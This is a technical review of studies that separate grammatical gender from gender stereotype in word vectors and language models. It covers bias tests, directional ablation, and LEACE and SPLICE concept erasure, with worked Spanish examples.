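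The mechanism doesn't depend on any link to men and women, since it also works in Swedish, whose two genders, common and neuter, don't correspond to male and female. In *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, Veeman and Basirat (2020) trained a classifier to predict a noun's gender from its vector, and it was right 91.4 percent of the time. Always guessing the more frequent gender would be right about 70 percent of the time. When they removed all articles from the vectors' training text, the classifier's accuracy fell to 85.6 percent, so articles carry a good part of the signal, but far from all of it.

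These experiments all used fixed word vectors, but the overlap also appears in models that recompute a word's vector for each sentence. When Xiao and Li removed a grammatical direction they had computed only from inanimate nouns, the gap between masculine and feminine job titles shrank by 7 to 27 percent, depending on the model and the type of text. Some reduction is expected, since *profesor* and *profesora* also differ in grammatical gender.

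### Grammar in a test designed for stereotype

Because of this overlap, a bias test designed for English can measure grammar instead of bias. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) trained ten sets of word vectors per language on film and television subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish. They then used a test that checks whether one list of words, such as career words, is closer to male words such as "boy" and another list, such as family words, is closer to female words such as "girl". The test's effect size can't exceed 2.

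In English, career words leaned male and family words leaned female, with an effect size of 1.6. The effect size was 0.85 in German, and the result was not statistically significant in either German or Spanish. Comparing masculine and feminine nouns for objects instead gave an effect size of 1.9 in both languages.

They had chosen objects whose gender differs between the two languages. "Sun" is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*), and "moon" is the other way round. The meaning of these words can't explain why masculine nouns leaned male in both languages, so grammar is the likely cause.

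This can distort a stereotype score in either direction. Suppose a Spanish career list contains *negocio* ("business") and *salario* ("salary"), which are masculine, and the family list contains *familia* and *boda* ("wedding"), which are feminine. The test could show an association between careers and men even if the training text contained no such stereotype. If the career words were feminine and the family words masculine, grammatical gender could hide a real stereotype.

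Balancing the lists helps, but the two signals don't simply add together. McCurdy and Serbetçi also compared career and family words using five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. Among the masculine nouns, the difference between career and family disappeared in both languages. Among the feminine nouns, it was larger, and in German it was statistically significant. The result is fragile because the test used so few words, but if it holds, subtracting a fixed amount for grammar wouldn't give a clean measure of stereotype.

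Converting the words in the training text to their dictionary forms almost eliminated the grammatical effect. It also reduced the career–family bias in English, which has no grammatical gender. That may be because the procedure turned "she" into "he", which removed evidence of real people's gender as well as grammatical markings.

### Does grammar make a bridge seem female?

The overlap described so far comes from word forms. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that a noun's grammatical gender changes how people think about the thing it names. If they are right, the text that models learn from would describe feminine objects in stereotypically feminine terms, and grammar would itself be a source of stereotype. Removing the stereotype while keeping the grammatical gender would then be much harder.

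The best-known evidence is an experiment by Lera Boroditsky and colleagues, in which German and Spanish speakers described objects in English. Kann recounts that German speakers, whose word for "key" is masculine (*Schlüssel*), called a key hard and jagged, while Spanish speakers, whose word is feminine (*llave*), called it elegant and fragile. The researchers published only a summary of the experiment, in a book chapter, and another team tried twice to replicate it and failed.

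*On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* found a small but statistically significant relationship between a noun's gender and the adjectives used with it in large collections of text. The relationship appeared in all six languages studied, including Russian and Polish. The study used the dictionary forms of adjectives to remove endings that mark gender. It didn't examine whether the adjectives were stereotyped or whether gender caused the choice of adjective.

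In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) looked for the same link in language models. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, describe common nouns with adjectives in ten languages, none of them Semitic. They translated the adjectives into English to remove the gendered endings and trained a classifier to guess each noun's gender from them. Its accuracy ranged from 54 percent in Hindi to 69 percent in Greek, with 63 percent in Spanish and 68 percent in Bulgarian. Leaving out nouns for people made little difference overall, though accuracy in Spanish fell to 55 percent.

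These figures are weaker than they look. About 76 percent of the Italian nouns were masculine, so always guessing "masculine" would probably have beaten the classifier's 68 percent. Still, in every language the classifier got more than half of the nouns of each gender right, so the adjectives carry some information about gender. Classifiers trained on nine of the languages also usually did better than chance on the tenth, though not when it was Hindi. Mihaylov and Shtedritski concluded that the models have similar biases in different languages.

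*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* considers another explanation, that a noun's meaning influences both its gender and its adjectives. Ordinary statistics give the probability of an adjective a for nouns of gender g as a sum over noun meanings n:

p(a | g) = Σ p(a | g, n) p(n | g)

The last term differs between genders, because masculine and feminine nouns name different things. The causal version gives both genders the same mix of meanings:

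p(a | do(g)) = Σ p(a | g, n) p(n)

The causal version estimates which adjectives writers would use if the nouns kept their meanings but had a different gender. The researchers applied both versions to Wikipedia text in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. In the ordinary version, knowing the gender reduced uncertainty about the adjective by 0.24 to 0.55 bits. In the causal version, the reduction was less than 0.001 bits in every language. This still differed from the result with shuffled gender labels, but it is too small to matter in practice.

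The result depends on how well the researchers represented meaning. They used both word vectors trained on text without adjectives and a database of relations between words. For Hebrew and Polish, the representations from the database barely matched human similarity ratings. The word vectors matched them much better and led to the same conclusion.

### How both findings can be true

In Spanish, many fruits are feminine and the trees they grow on are masculine, as with *la manzana* ("apple") and *el manzano* ("apple tree"), or *la cereza* ("cherry") and *el cerezo* ("cherry tree"). If a model calls fruit "juicy" and trees "tall", a classifier can use those adjectives to help predict a noun's gender, even though they describe the fruit and trees themselves and would fit just as well if the genders were reversed.

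Suppose a list has equal numbers of fruits and trees, and 80 percent of the fruits and 20 percent of the trees are feminine. If "juicy" describes half of the fruits and none of the trees, it applies to 40 percent of the feminine nouns and 10 percent of the masculine ones. If each gender had the same mix of fruits and trees, "juicy" would apply to 25 percent of both. Italian fruit names also tend to be feminine and tree names masculine (*la ciliegia* is the cherry and *il ciliegio* the tree), so a classifier trained on Spanish would do well on Italian too.

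Grammatical gender and meaning are related well beyond words for fruit. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) compared the genders of inanimate nouns in 18 languages with their meanings. It represented meaning with word vectors from five languages without grammatical gender, including English and Turkish, so gender agreement couldn't affect the vectors. The correlation was significant for 55 of the 90 language pairs. Related languages also had more similar patterns, which would help a classifier transfer between them.

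The adjectives in *What an Elegant Bridge* can therefore predict a noun's grammatical gender even if that gender didn't influence them. This explanation is more likely, but nobody in this dispute has settled the question for language models. Mihaylov and Shtedritski didn't control for meaning, and the causal study analysed Wikipedia text rather than descriptions written by a model. Comparing near-synonyms of different gender, such as *viaggio* and *gita*, would test this more directly.

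Grammatical gender does affect content when a noun refers to a person. The image generators that Saeed and colleagues tested produced more men when the noun was masculine, but other words in the prompt changed to agree with the noun. The French prompt contained *une seule* ("a single") and *engagée* ("engaged") with a feminine noun, and *un seul* and *engagé* with a masculine one. The generators may have been responding to these words as much as to the noun.

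Treating feminine agreement as evidence of a woman is a mistake with *une sentinelle*, a guard who may well be a man. It is correct with *une journaliste engagée* ("a committed journalist"), because *journaliste* has the same form for both sexes and only the words around it show that she is a woman. An edit that stopped a model from using agreement this way would fix the error with *sentinelle* but cause one with *journaliste*.

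## Can separate directions for grammar and stereotype be found?

Gonen and colleagues found that a he/she direction carries only part of the grammatical gender in Italian word vectors, so it may be possible to subtract the grammatical part from such a direction and edit with what remains. Zhou and colleagues tried this on Spanish and French word vectors. Later studies mostly did the opposite, removing grammar and keeping the rest.

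### Two lists of words, two directions

To find their semantic gender direction, Zhou and colleagues subtracted one vector from the other in word pairs such as *hombre* and *mujer*. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for clearly more of the variation than any other.

Most nouns for things have no opposite-gender partner to subtract. The feminine noun *cuchara* ("spoon"), for example, has no masculine version in Spanish. To find a direction for grammatical gender, Zhou and colleagues therefore applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns. LDA finds the direction that best separates two groups, giving less weight to dimensions in which the words within each group vary a lot. On nouns left out of the calculation, this direction predicted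 gender correctly 92 percent of the time in Spanish and 83 percent in French.

The cosine of 0.389 between the two directions corresponds to an angle of 67 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated directions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overlap to words such as *mujer* and *doctora*, which are feminine in both grammar and meaning. Their list of nouns for the grammatical direction also included words for people, such as "woman", so part of the overlap may come from the choice of nouns.

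The next step makes the two directions independent. Let p be the semantic direction and g the grammatical one, both of length one. Subtracting the part of p that lies along g gives

s = p − (p·g)g

Since s·g = 0, moving a word along s leaves its projection onto g unchanged. s keeps √(1 − 0.389²), or 92 percent, of the length of p and points only 23 degrees away from p.

The subtraction treats everything the two directions share as grammar. This helps protect agreement, but any stereotype in the shared part stays in the vectors. The subtraction also protects only g, so s may still overlap with other directions that carry grammatical gender.

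### Centring *enfermero* and *enfermera*

In a plot of a few Spanish words by Zhou and colleagues, the masculine and feminine forms of a profession lie about equally far from zero on g, but the feminine forms lie further from zero on s. Zhou and colleagues treat this asymmetry as the bias to remove.

They ablate s from inanimate nouns, but for a profession they only shift its two forms along s until their midpoint is zero. Suppose positive numbers mean male and the readings are as follows.

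| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *enfermero* / *enfermera* (nurse) | 0.1 / −0.3 | 0.2 / −0.2 |
| *ingeniero* / *ingeniera* (engineer) | 0.3 / −0.1 | 0.2 / −0.2 |

Both nurse vectors move 0.1 towards the male side, and both engineer vectors move 0.1 towards the female side. Nursing no longer leans female, but *enfermero* and *enfermera* are still 0.4 apart, so their vectors still distinguish a man from a woman. In effect, this is steering with a different α for each profession. Ablating s would have set all four readings to zero and removed the factual gender along with the stereotype.

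The method needs a pair of forms to centre, so Zhou and colleagues left out nouns with a single form, such as French *médecin* ("doctor"). They ended up with 58 professions in Spanish but only 23 in French. Russian *vrač* ("doctor") and many other Russian words for professions would cause the same problem.

They also tried using English. In a vector space shared by both languages, the English word "nurse" can replace zero as the midpoint for the two Spanish forms. Another option is to remove the gender direction from the English vectors before aligning the Spanish ones with them. The best version overall did this and then centred each Spanish pair on zero. The table gives its results.

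| Measure | Spanish before | Spanish after | French before | French after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score | 3.69 | 0.31 | 2.34 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.739 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| English words translated correctly (%) | 79.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |
| Adjective test, feminine | 0.207 | 0.345 | 0.166 | 0.313 |
| Adjective test, masculine | 0.694 | 0.640 | 0.655 | 0.639 |

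Centring accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the bias score. It lowered the Spanish score to 0.31 even without using English, while correcting English alone lowered it only to 3.57.

### What the bias score leaves out

For each profession word, Zhou and colleagues subtract its average cosine similarity to female words from its average similarity to male words. They add up these differences separately for the masculine and feminine forms, and the bias score is the difference between the sizes of the two totals. A Spanish score of 3.69 over 58 professions means that one set of forms leaned further towards its own gender than the other by an average of 0.064 per profession.

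The score adds up the professions before comparing masculine and feminine forms, so opposite stereotypes can cancel out. If the invented readings above were the similarity differences, the totals before the edit would be 0.4 for masculine forms and −0.4 for feminine forms, and the score would be zero even though nursing leaned female and engineering leaned male. The fall from 3.69 to 0.31 therefore shows that feminine forms as a group no longer lean further from zero than masculine ones. It doesn't directly show that each profession lost its stereotype, although the method centres each pair separately.

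A large fall was also likely from the start, because the test uses the same kind of male and female words that defined the semantic direction, and the edit had made the professions symmetrical on most of that direction.

Scores for single professions are closer to what people usually mean by stereotype. Before any edit, the English and Spanish scores had a correlation of 0.45. "Nurse" and "mathematician" each leaned toward the same gender in both languages, but some others, such as "chef", did not.

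The adjective test comes closest to measuring grammatical agreement. To find the Spanish word for "doctor", it takes the English vector for "doctor", subtracts the vector for "good" and adds the vector for *buena*, the feminine form of "good" in Spanish. The Spanish word nearest the result should be *doctora*, or *doctor* if *bueno* is added instead. Zhou and colleagues combined seven adjectives with every profession and scored each answer as one divided by the rank of the correct word, so a correct word in fifth place scores 0.2.

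In Spanish, the gap between masculine and feminine scores shrank from 0.487 to 0.295. Feminine scores rose by 0.138, but masculine scores fell by 0.054. The gap alone therefore overstates the improvement, since more than a quarter of the narrowing came from worse masculine answers. In French, masculine scores fell by only 0.016.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their method may not remove all the bias. Gonen and Goldberg had already shown in English that stereotyped words still form groups after researchers correct their positions on a gender direction. That check doesn't carry over directly to Spanish, where feminine words should group together because of their grammar. A Spanish version could compare only feminine forms and test whether *enfermera* still lies closer to *secretaria* ("secretary") than to *ingeniera*. All three have the same grammatical gender, so it couldn't explain the difference.

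### Removing grammar in five languages

If the aim is to measure stereotype rather than edit it, grammatical gender is the part to remove. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, 2022) does this for word vectors in French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. One direction rarely holds all the grammatical gender, so the method repeatedly finds a grammatical direction and removes it. This lowered the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a noun's gender from 96 to 50 percent, which is no better than chance when choosing between masculine and feminine.

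They also measured how much more strongly masculine nouns are associated with male words than feminine nouns are, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Removing grammatical gender lowered this effect by an average of 1.3 in French, German and Italian, but only by 0.56 in Polish and Spanish, where the grammatical signal remained strong. Across the five languages, more than 90 percent of 10,000 inanimate nouns became less associated with their own grammatical gender.

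Kann found almost no trace of grammatical gender in Polish when she looked for a single dimension, yet here the Polish signal was hard to remove. Both results would make sense if gender in Polish were spread over many directions, but neither study tested this.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan compared the cleaned vectors with national scores on implicit association tests to check whether the vectors now captured stereotype more accurately. These tests measure how quickly people sort words when, for example, science words share a key with male words rather than female ones. Eight of the ten comparisons matched. The exceptions were the science tests in Polish and Spanish, the languages whose vectors kept the most grammatical gender.

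Grammatical gender left in the word vectors could well explain both failures. Many names of sciences are feminine in these languages, such as Spanish *física* and *química* and Polish *fizyka* and *chemia* ("physics" and "chemistry"). Their endings would make science look more associated with women and hide a stereotype that links it to men. National scores are also an imprecise standard for judging word vectors, particularly in Spanish, because its texts come from some twenty countries.

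This evidence suggests that grammar and stereotype are at least partly separable in five languages, including one Slavic language. But the edit it tests removes grammatical gender, which makes it unsuitable for a model that has to write. A Spanish model edited this way might give a cleaner stereotype score and still be unable to choose between *la mesa blanca* and *el mesa blanco*.

### Vectors that change with the sentence

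Xiao and Li looked for a grammatical direction in four models that recompute a word's vector for each sentence. BETO is a Spanish model, CamemBERT is a French one, and mBERT and XLM-R are multilingual. All four are encoders, which read a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right.

Xiao and Li used only inanimate nouns, which avoids the problem of having "woman" in the list. They took each noun's vector from the final layer, once in fixed template sentences and once in sentences from Wikipedia. Vectors from natural sentences also contain information about things other than the noun. If *falda* ("skirt") often appears in sentences about women, for example, its vector may pick up some of that association and carry it into the grammatical direction.

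They compared three ways of finding the direction. The centroid method takes the difference between the masculine and feminine averages. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin, and the direction is at right angles to that boundary. The third method was LDA, which Zhou and colleagues had used.

After removing each direction, Xiao and Li calculated two scores. Noun reduction is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns that disappears. Occupation preservation is the share of the gap between job titles such as *profesor* and *profesora* that remains. Ideally, both would be 1. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

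| Method | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

The figures are averages over models, languages, types of text and ways of weighting the nouns.

### A metric that would always give zero

The paper's definitions don't fit these scores. Its equations remove the direction g from every vector and then measure what remains along g, which is zero for every word. All three methods would then have a noun reduction of 1, an occupation preservation of 0 and a combined score of 0.

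The published scores are nothing like this, so the calculation must have used a different direction. A later definition in the paper refers to the gap between nouns "along the raw semantic gender direction", meaning a direction that separates men from women. The scores make sense on that reading, which is probably the right one.

Even so, the centroid method had a large advantage from the start. Let m be the difference between the average masculine vector and the average feminine one. The centroid direction is m scaled to length one, so g = m/|m|, and removing it changes the difference to

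m − (m·g)g = m − |m|g = 0

The two averages are now identical, so the gap between them is zero along every direction, including the semantic one. Xiao and Li tested on nouns they hadn't used to compute g, and their averages will differ slightly from those of the nouns they did use. But with nearly 6,000 nouns per language, the difference should be small, so a noun reduction close to 1 is almost automatic.

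The other two methods don't have this property. Suppose that masculine and feminine nouns differ by the same amount in two dimensions, but the second varies much more from noun to noun. LDA relies mostly on the first because it predicts gender more reliably, so removing the LDA direction leaves most of the gap in the second. The direction that best predicts gender can therefore differ from the direction that closes the gap, so the low score of 0.442 doesn't mean that LDA is bad at recognising grammatical gender.

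Xiao and Li conclude from the comparison that grammatical gender is better described as a shift between two groups than as a boundary between them. The algebra explains the centroid's lead more simply. It also helps explain why noun reduction usually fell when they gave less weight to nouns that seemed to carry stereotype, because a weighted average no longer matches the plain average that the score depends on.

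The same distinction matters for the edit by Zhou and colleagues. They made their semantic direction independent of an LDA direction, so the edit doesn't change the LDA classifier's output. But it could still narrow the gap between the averages of masculine and feminine nouns, and a later part of a model might depend on that gap.

### Are templates better than natural text?

The next table compares centroid-method results for the two kinds of sentence, with all nouns weighted equally. Each cell lists noun reduction, occupation preservation and the combined score, in that order.

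| Model | Templates | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, BETO | 0.980 / 0.921 / 0.949 | 0.966 / 0.914 / 0.939 |
| Spanish, mBERT | 0.977 / 0.783 / 0.870 | 0.970 / 0.812 / 0.884 |
| Spanish, XLM-R | 0.957 / 0.829 / 0.888 | 0.948 / 0.859 / 0.901 |
| French, CamemBERT | 0.989 / 0.784 / 0.875 | 0.982 / 0.729 / 0.837 |
| French, mBERT | 0.968 / 0.767 / 0.855 | 0.957 / 0.742 / 0.836 |
| French, XLM-R | 0.980 / 0.759 / 0.855 | 0.964 / 0.778 / 0.860 |

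The choice of text seems to matter less than the choice of model, although Xiao and Li conclude that templates are better than every version based on natural text. Templates do give a higher noun reduction in all six rows, but only by 0.007 to 0.016. On the combined score, which Xiao and Li chose as their main measure, Wikipedia sentences do better in three of the six rows. Templates have a clear lead only in French CamemBERT and a smaller one in French mBERT.

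Occupation preservation is the more informative score because no formula determines it in advance. Removing the grammatical direction left most of the distance between *profesor* and *profesora* in every row, so these models represent something about male and female professionals beyond the gender of the noun. The result covers only two closely related Romance languages and one layer of each model. Xiao and Li doubt that it would automatically extend to languages with a neuter gender or with endings that combine gender and case, as in Russian.

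### Three kinds of gender, two directions

The distance remaining between *profesor* and *profesora* may reflect factual gender rather than stereotype, since *profesora* means a woman who teaches. A high preservation score shows that the combined signal from factual gender and stereotype remains after grammatical gender is removed, but not how much each contributes.

The direction that Zhou and colleagues used for their edit has the same limitation, and they could protect factual gender only because they had a list of paired job titles. Protecting it without a list would require a direction that separates factual gender from stereotype.

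Some evidence from English suggests that this is possible. *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) used probes to find separate components for factual gender and bias in a contextual model. But English nouns have no grammatical gender, which is what makes Spanish difficult, so the experiment doesn't test whether that can be separated too. None of these studies isolates all three signals in one model and one language.

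### From nouns to sentences

Zhou and colleagues rank single words, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan compare word vectors, and Xiao and Li measure gaps between vectors. None of them has a model write a sentence after the edit.

That matters because a model that translates "The doctor is tired" into Spanish has to produce *el* or *la* before the noun. At that point, the relevant activations are those of the words it has already processed, including the English "doctor". Xiao and Li computed their direction from the vectors of nouns already in the sentence, in models that also process the words after them. The same direction may not exist, or may have no effect, when a model is selecting an article.

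Later in the sentence, the gender may reach *cansado* or *cansada* along yet another direction, which no list of nouns would reveal. A suitable experiment would compute s inside a model that generates text, ablate it at every word, and compare the probabilities of *la doctora está cansada* and *la doctora está cansado* before and after.

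## What does linear erasure guarantee, and when must it harm agreement?

A researcher can calculate some of the damage from an edit before running the model. For ablation and steering, this requires only the angle between two directions. For LEACE, a stronger method that erases a label instead of a chosen direction, it requires the correlation between two predictions.

### Two directions 67 degrees apart

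The semantic direction p and the grammatical direction g that Zhou and colleagues found in Spanish have a cosine of 0.389. In the plane containing both, let g be (1, 0) and p be (0.389, 0.921). The table shows what each edit does to a purely grammatical vector (g) and a purely semantic one (p).

| Edit | Reading of g along g | Reading of p along p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate p | 0.85 | 0 |
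| Make p independent of g, then ablate it | 1 | 0.15 |
| Steer along p by α | 1 + 0.389α | 1 + α |

Ablating p removes 15 percent of the grammatical vector (0.389², as calculated above). Making p orthogonal to g before ablating it protects the grammatical vector but leaves 15 percent of the semantic reading in place, because the ablation no longer removes the part of p that lies along g.

Real words mix the two signals, and their losses can be larger. Ablation lowers a word's grammatical reading by 0.389 times its semantic reading. Suppose positive numbers mean male or masculine, and a masculine noun has a grammatical reading of 1 along g and a semantic reading of 3 along p. Ablation changes its grammatical reading to 1 − 1.17 = −0.17, which is feminine. Steering with α = −3 would cause the same change in every noun with a grammatical reading of 1, whatever its semantic reading.

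An oblique projection can delete p and keep g whole even when the two aren't at right angles. It treats an activation as a sum ag + bp and deletes only bp, which avoids both losses in the table. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that any such map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − q²), where q is the cosine between g and p. The minimum stretch is about 9 percent when q is 0.389 and more than threefold when q is 0.95. Noise along those vectors grows by the same factor. If the two directions are exactly opposite, no such map exists. Samanta and colleagues placed two features in opposite directions in a small network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Removing one feature's direction raised the reconstruction error for the other from 0.020 to 0.046.

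### The LEACE theorem

Gonen and colleagues found with Italian nouns that information can remain even when the reading along one direction is zero. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) starts from a label rather than a direction, and guarantees that no linear classifier can recover that label.

Let X be the activation for a randomly chosen word, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of entries varies together. Let Z be the label to erase, such as 1 for a profession with a male stereotype and −1 for one with a female stereotype. Among all maps of the form r(x) = Px + b, LEACE finds the one that minimises

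E‖r(X) − X‖²  subject to  Cov(r(X), Z) = 0

In words, it makes the smallest average squared change that leaves no entry of the activation correlated with the label. The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

Here W "whitens" the activations by rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction. Π keeps only the part of the whitened activations that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

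For a single label, and if Σ has an inverse, the formula becomes easier to read. Let c = Cov(X, Z), a vector with one covariance for each entry of the activation. Then

Ẑ(x) = (Σ⁻¹c)·(x − μ)

r(x) = x − [Ẑ(x) / Var(Ẑ)] c

Ẑ is the best linear prediction of the label's deviation from its average. LEACE subtracts a multiple of the vector c proportional to Ẑ. The covariance between a least-squares prediction and its label equals the prediction's variance, so the covariance with the label after the edit is c − c = 0.

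This formula combines two of the methods that Xiao and Li compared as alternatives. For a label with two values, c points along the centroid direction (the difference between the group averages), and Σ⁻¹c points along the LDA direction. LEACE measures each word along the LDA direction and corrects it along the centroid direction. These directions usually differ, so the projection is normally oblique.

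Belrose and colleagues prove that the covariance is zero exactly when both groups have the same average activation, and that this happens exactly when no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, for any convex measure of error. The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to fit the edit, but only approximately for new text.

LEACE also removes very few dimensions. It removed 17 to erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, an English encoder. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction it uses, took out 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information readable.

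Another English test shows how narrow the guarantee is. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, which reduced gender classifiers to chance. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The average gap between how often the profession classifier was right for men and for women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors.

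### When a second label survives

Nothing in the LEACE constraint mentions grammatical gender. Let Y be the grammatical gender label, let k = Cov(X, Y), and let Ŷ be the best linear prediction of Y from the activations. Applying r to the activations gives

Cov(r(X), Y) = k − [Cov(Ẑ, Ŷ) / Var(Ẑ)] c

The covariance with grammatical gender stays exactly the same only if the linear predictions of the two labels are uncorrelated, meaning Cov(Ẑ, Ŷ) is zero. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives an equivalent geometric condition, which is that c and k must be at right angles after whitening. Being at right angles in the original space isn't enough.

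The size of the loss follows from the same formula. Every linear reading of an edited activation is also a linear reading of the original one, but only readings uncorrelated with Ẑ remain. The best remaining prediction of Y is therefore Ŷ minus whatever Ẑ could predict of it. If linear readings explained a share R² of the variance in Y before the edit, and ρ is the correlation between Ŷ and Ẑ, the share afterwards is

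R²(1 − ρ²)

### *Enfermera*, *ingeniero* and a correlation of 0.6

Suppose we have 100 occurrences of Spanish job titles, and their grammatical gender usually fits the stereotype. *Enfermera* and *ingeniero* appear 40 times each, while *enfermero* and *ingeniera* appear 10 times each. Let y be 1 for masculine forms and −1 for feminine forms, and let z be 1 for engineers and −1 for nurses. The two labels agree 80 times and disagree 20 times, so their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

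Suppose the activation is (y, z), so both labels can be read from it exactly. Then c = (0.6, 1) and Ẑ = z, so LEACE turns (y, z) into (y − 0.6z, 0). The table compares this result with that for a crossed sample, in which the four forms are equally common.

| Form | Grammatical reading before | Count, ordinary sample | Reading after LEACE | Count, crossed sample | Reading after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
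| *enfermera* | −1 | 40 | −0.4 | 25 | −1 |
| *enfermero* | 1 | 10 | 1.6 | 25 | 1 |
| *ingeniera* | −1 | 10 | −1.6 | 25 | −1 |
| *ingeniero* | 1 | 40 | 0.4 | 25 | 1 |

In the ordinary sample, the explained variance of grammatical gender falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Deleting only the second entry would leave the grammar intact, but it wouldn't satisfy the LEACE constraint, because anyone who knows a form is feminine can guess "nurse" and be right 80 percent of the time. LEACE therefore has to weaken the grammatical signal as well to hide the stereotype from every linear classifier.

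That doesn't have to cause an agreement error, because all four readings still have the correct sign. A model that used only the sign would still write *la enfermera está cansada*. But *enfermera* and *ingeniero* have lost 60 percent of their margin. If later layers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of misreading their gender would rise from about 2 to 21 percent. For *enfermero* and *ingeniera*, it would fall below 0.1 percent.

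Errors would then cluster in the most common and most stereotypical phrases. Scores would still improve on an agreement test made up of counter-stereotypical phrases, which many bias researchers would naturally choose.

The edit hasn't hidden the stereotype within each gender either. Among the feminine forms, nurses are now at −0.4 and engineers at −1.6, so a linear classifier applied only to feminine forms can separate them perfectly.

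### Crossing stereotype with grammatical gender

In the crossed sample the correlation is zero, so c becomes (0, 1) and LEACE removes only the second entry, leaving grammatical gender intact. Most Spanish profession nouns have two forms, so a researcher can build such a sample by using each form equally often. This changes only the data used to fit the edit, and the model needs no retraining.

Crossing the labels guarantees uncorrelated predictions if at least one of the two labels is perfectly readable. Otherwise, the predictions can still be correlated because of how the model represents the labels. In the extreme case where the activation is a single number, y + z, the best predictions of the two labels are identical even in a crossed sample, and erasing one label erases the whole activation.

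After crossing, however, the guarantee holds for the crossed sample but not for ordinary text, where *enfermera* is still more common than *enfermero* and grammatical gender still predicts the stereotype well. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable when two labels are correlated. No edit can then hide one label from linear classifiers both across the whole dataset and within each group of the other label, unless it also removes the linear signal for the other label.

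For agreement, it is better to hide the stereotype within each gender. This stops *enfermera* and *ingeniera* from differing in ways that reveal the stereotype, but lets a feminine form stay feminine. He and colleagues built a version of LEACE that does this without a crossed sample, by removing the covariance with the unwanted label separately within each group. In the *enfermera* example, it would turn (y, z) into (y, 0.6y). The second entry then only repeats the grammatical gender, so it reveals nothing more about the stereotype than the gender does.

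So far the evidence for this version comes from images. He and colleagues tried to keep the diagnosis of a collapsed lung readable in chest X-ray data while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. The two labels often occur together. Their version recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under ordinary LEACE, and the leakage within each group stayed close to LEACE's. This version would not help with the single number y + z.

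### Amplifying what is left

Holsteg and colleagues keep the constraint that Z must be unreadable across the whole dataset and add a second, that the covariance with Y must not change. Their method, SPLICE, is an oblique projection that sends c to zero and leaves k unchanged. It works unless c and k point in the same direction.

In the ordinary sample above, SPLICE divides the first entry of LEACE's result by 0.64, so *enfermera* becomes −0.625 instead of −0.4 and *ingeniera* −2.5 instead of −1.6. (It also restores part of the second entry, as a copy of the first.) The division restores the average signal to full strength, but it also increases the differences between nurses and engineers, so the explained variance is still 0.64. Holsteg and colleagues prove that, in general, a newly fitted linear classifier with no penalty on large weights makes identical predictions after any two projections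 that remove the same directions.

The difference matters when nobody refits anything, which is usual with language models. Holsteg and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models and measured how strongly English profession words pushed the models towards "he" or "she". Each word had one score for its stereotype and another for its factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he", so 1 means no influence.

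| Model and score | Unedited | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual gender | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual gender | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in both models, but it raised the signal above its original value in one and lost almost a third of it in the other. So preserving a covariance doesn't preserve behaviour exactly. Holsteg and colleagues suggest that SPLICE could remove gender bias while keeping grammatical gender, but this English test measures only factual gender. They also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

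### The dual-debiasing theorem

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, aim to erase stereotype while keeping factual gender, and offer a theorem about when LEACE already does so. Let Z_b be the bias label and Z_f the label to keep. The theorem has two assumptions:

- Z_b and Z_f are independent once the activation X is known.
- X correlates with the two labels through subspaces that are at right angles to each other.

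LEACE fitted to erase Z_b therefore leaves Cov(X, Z_f) unchanged. The theorem doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it should also apply to grammatical gender.

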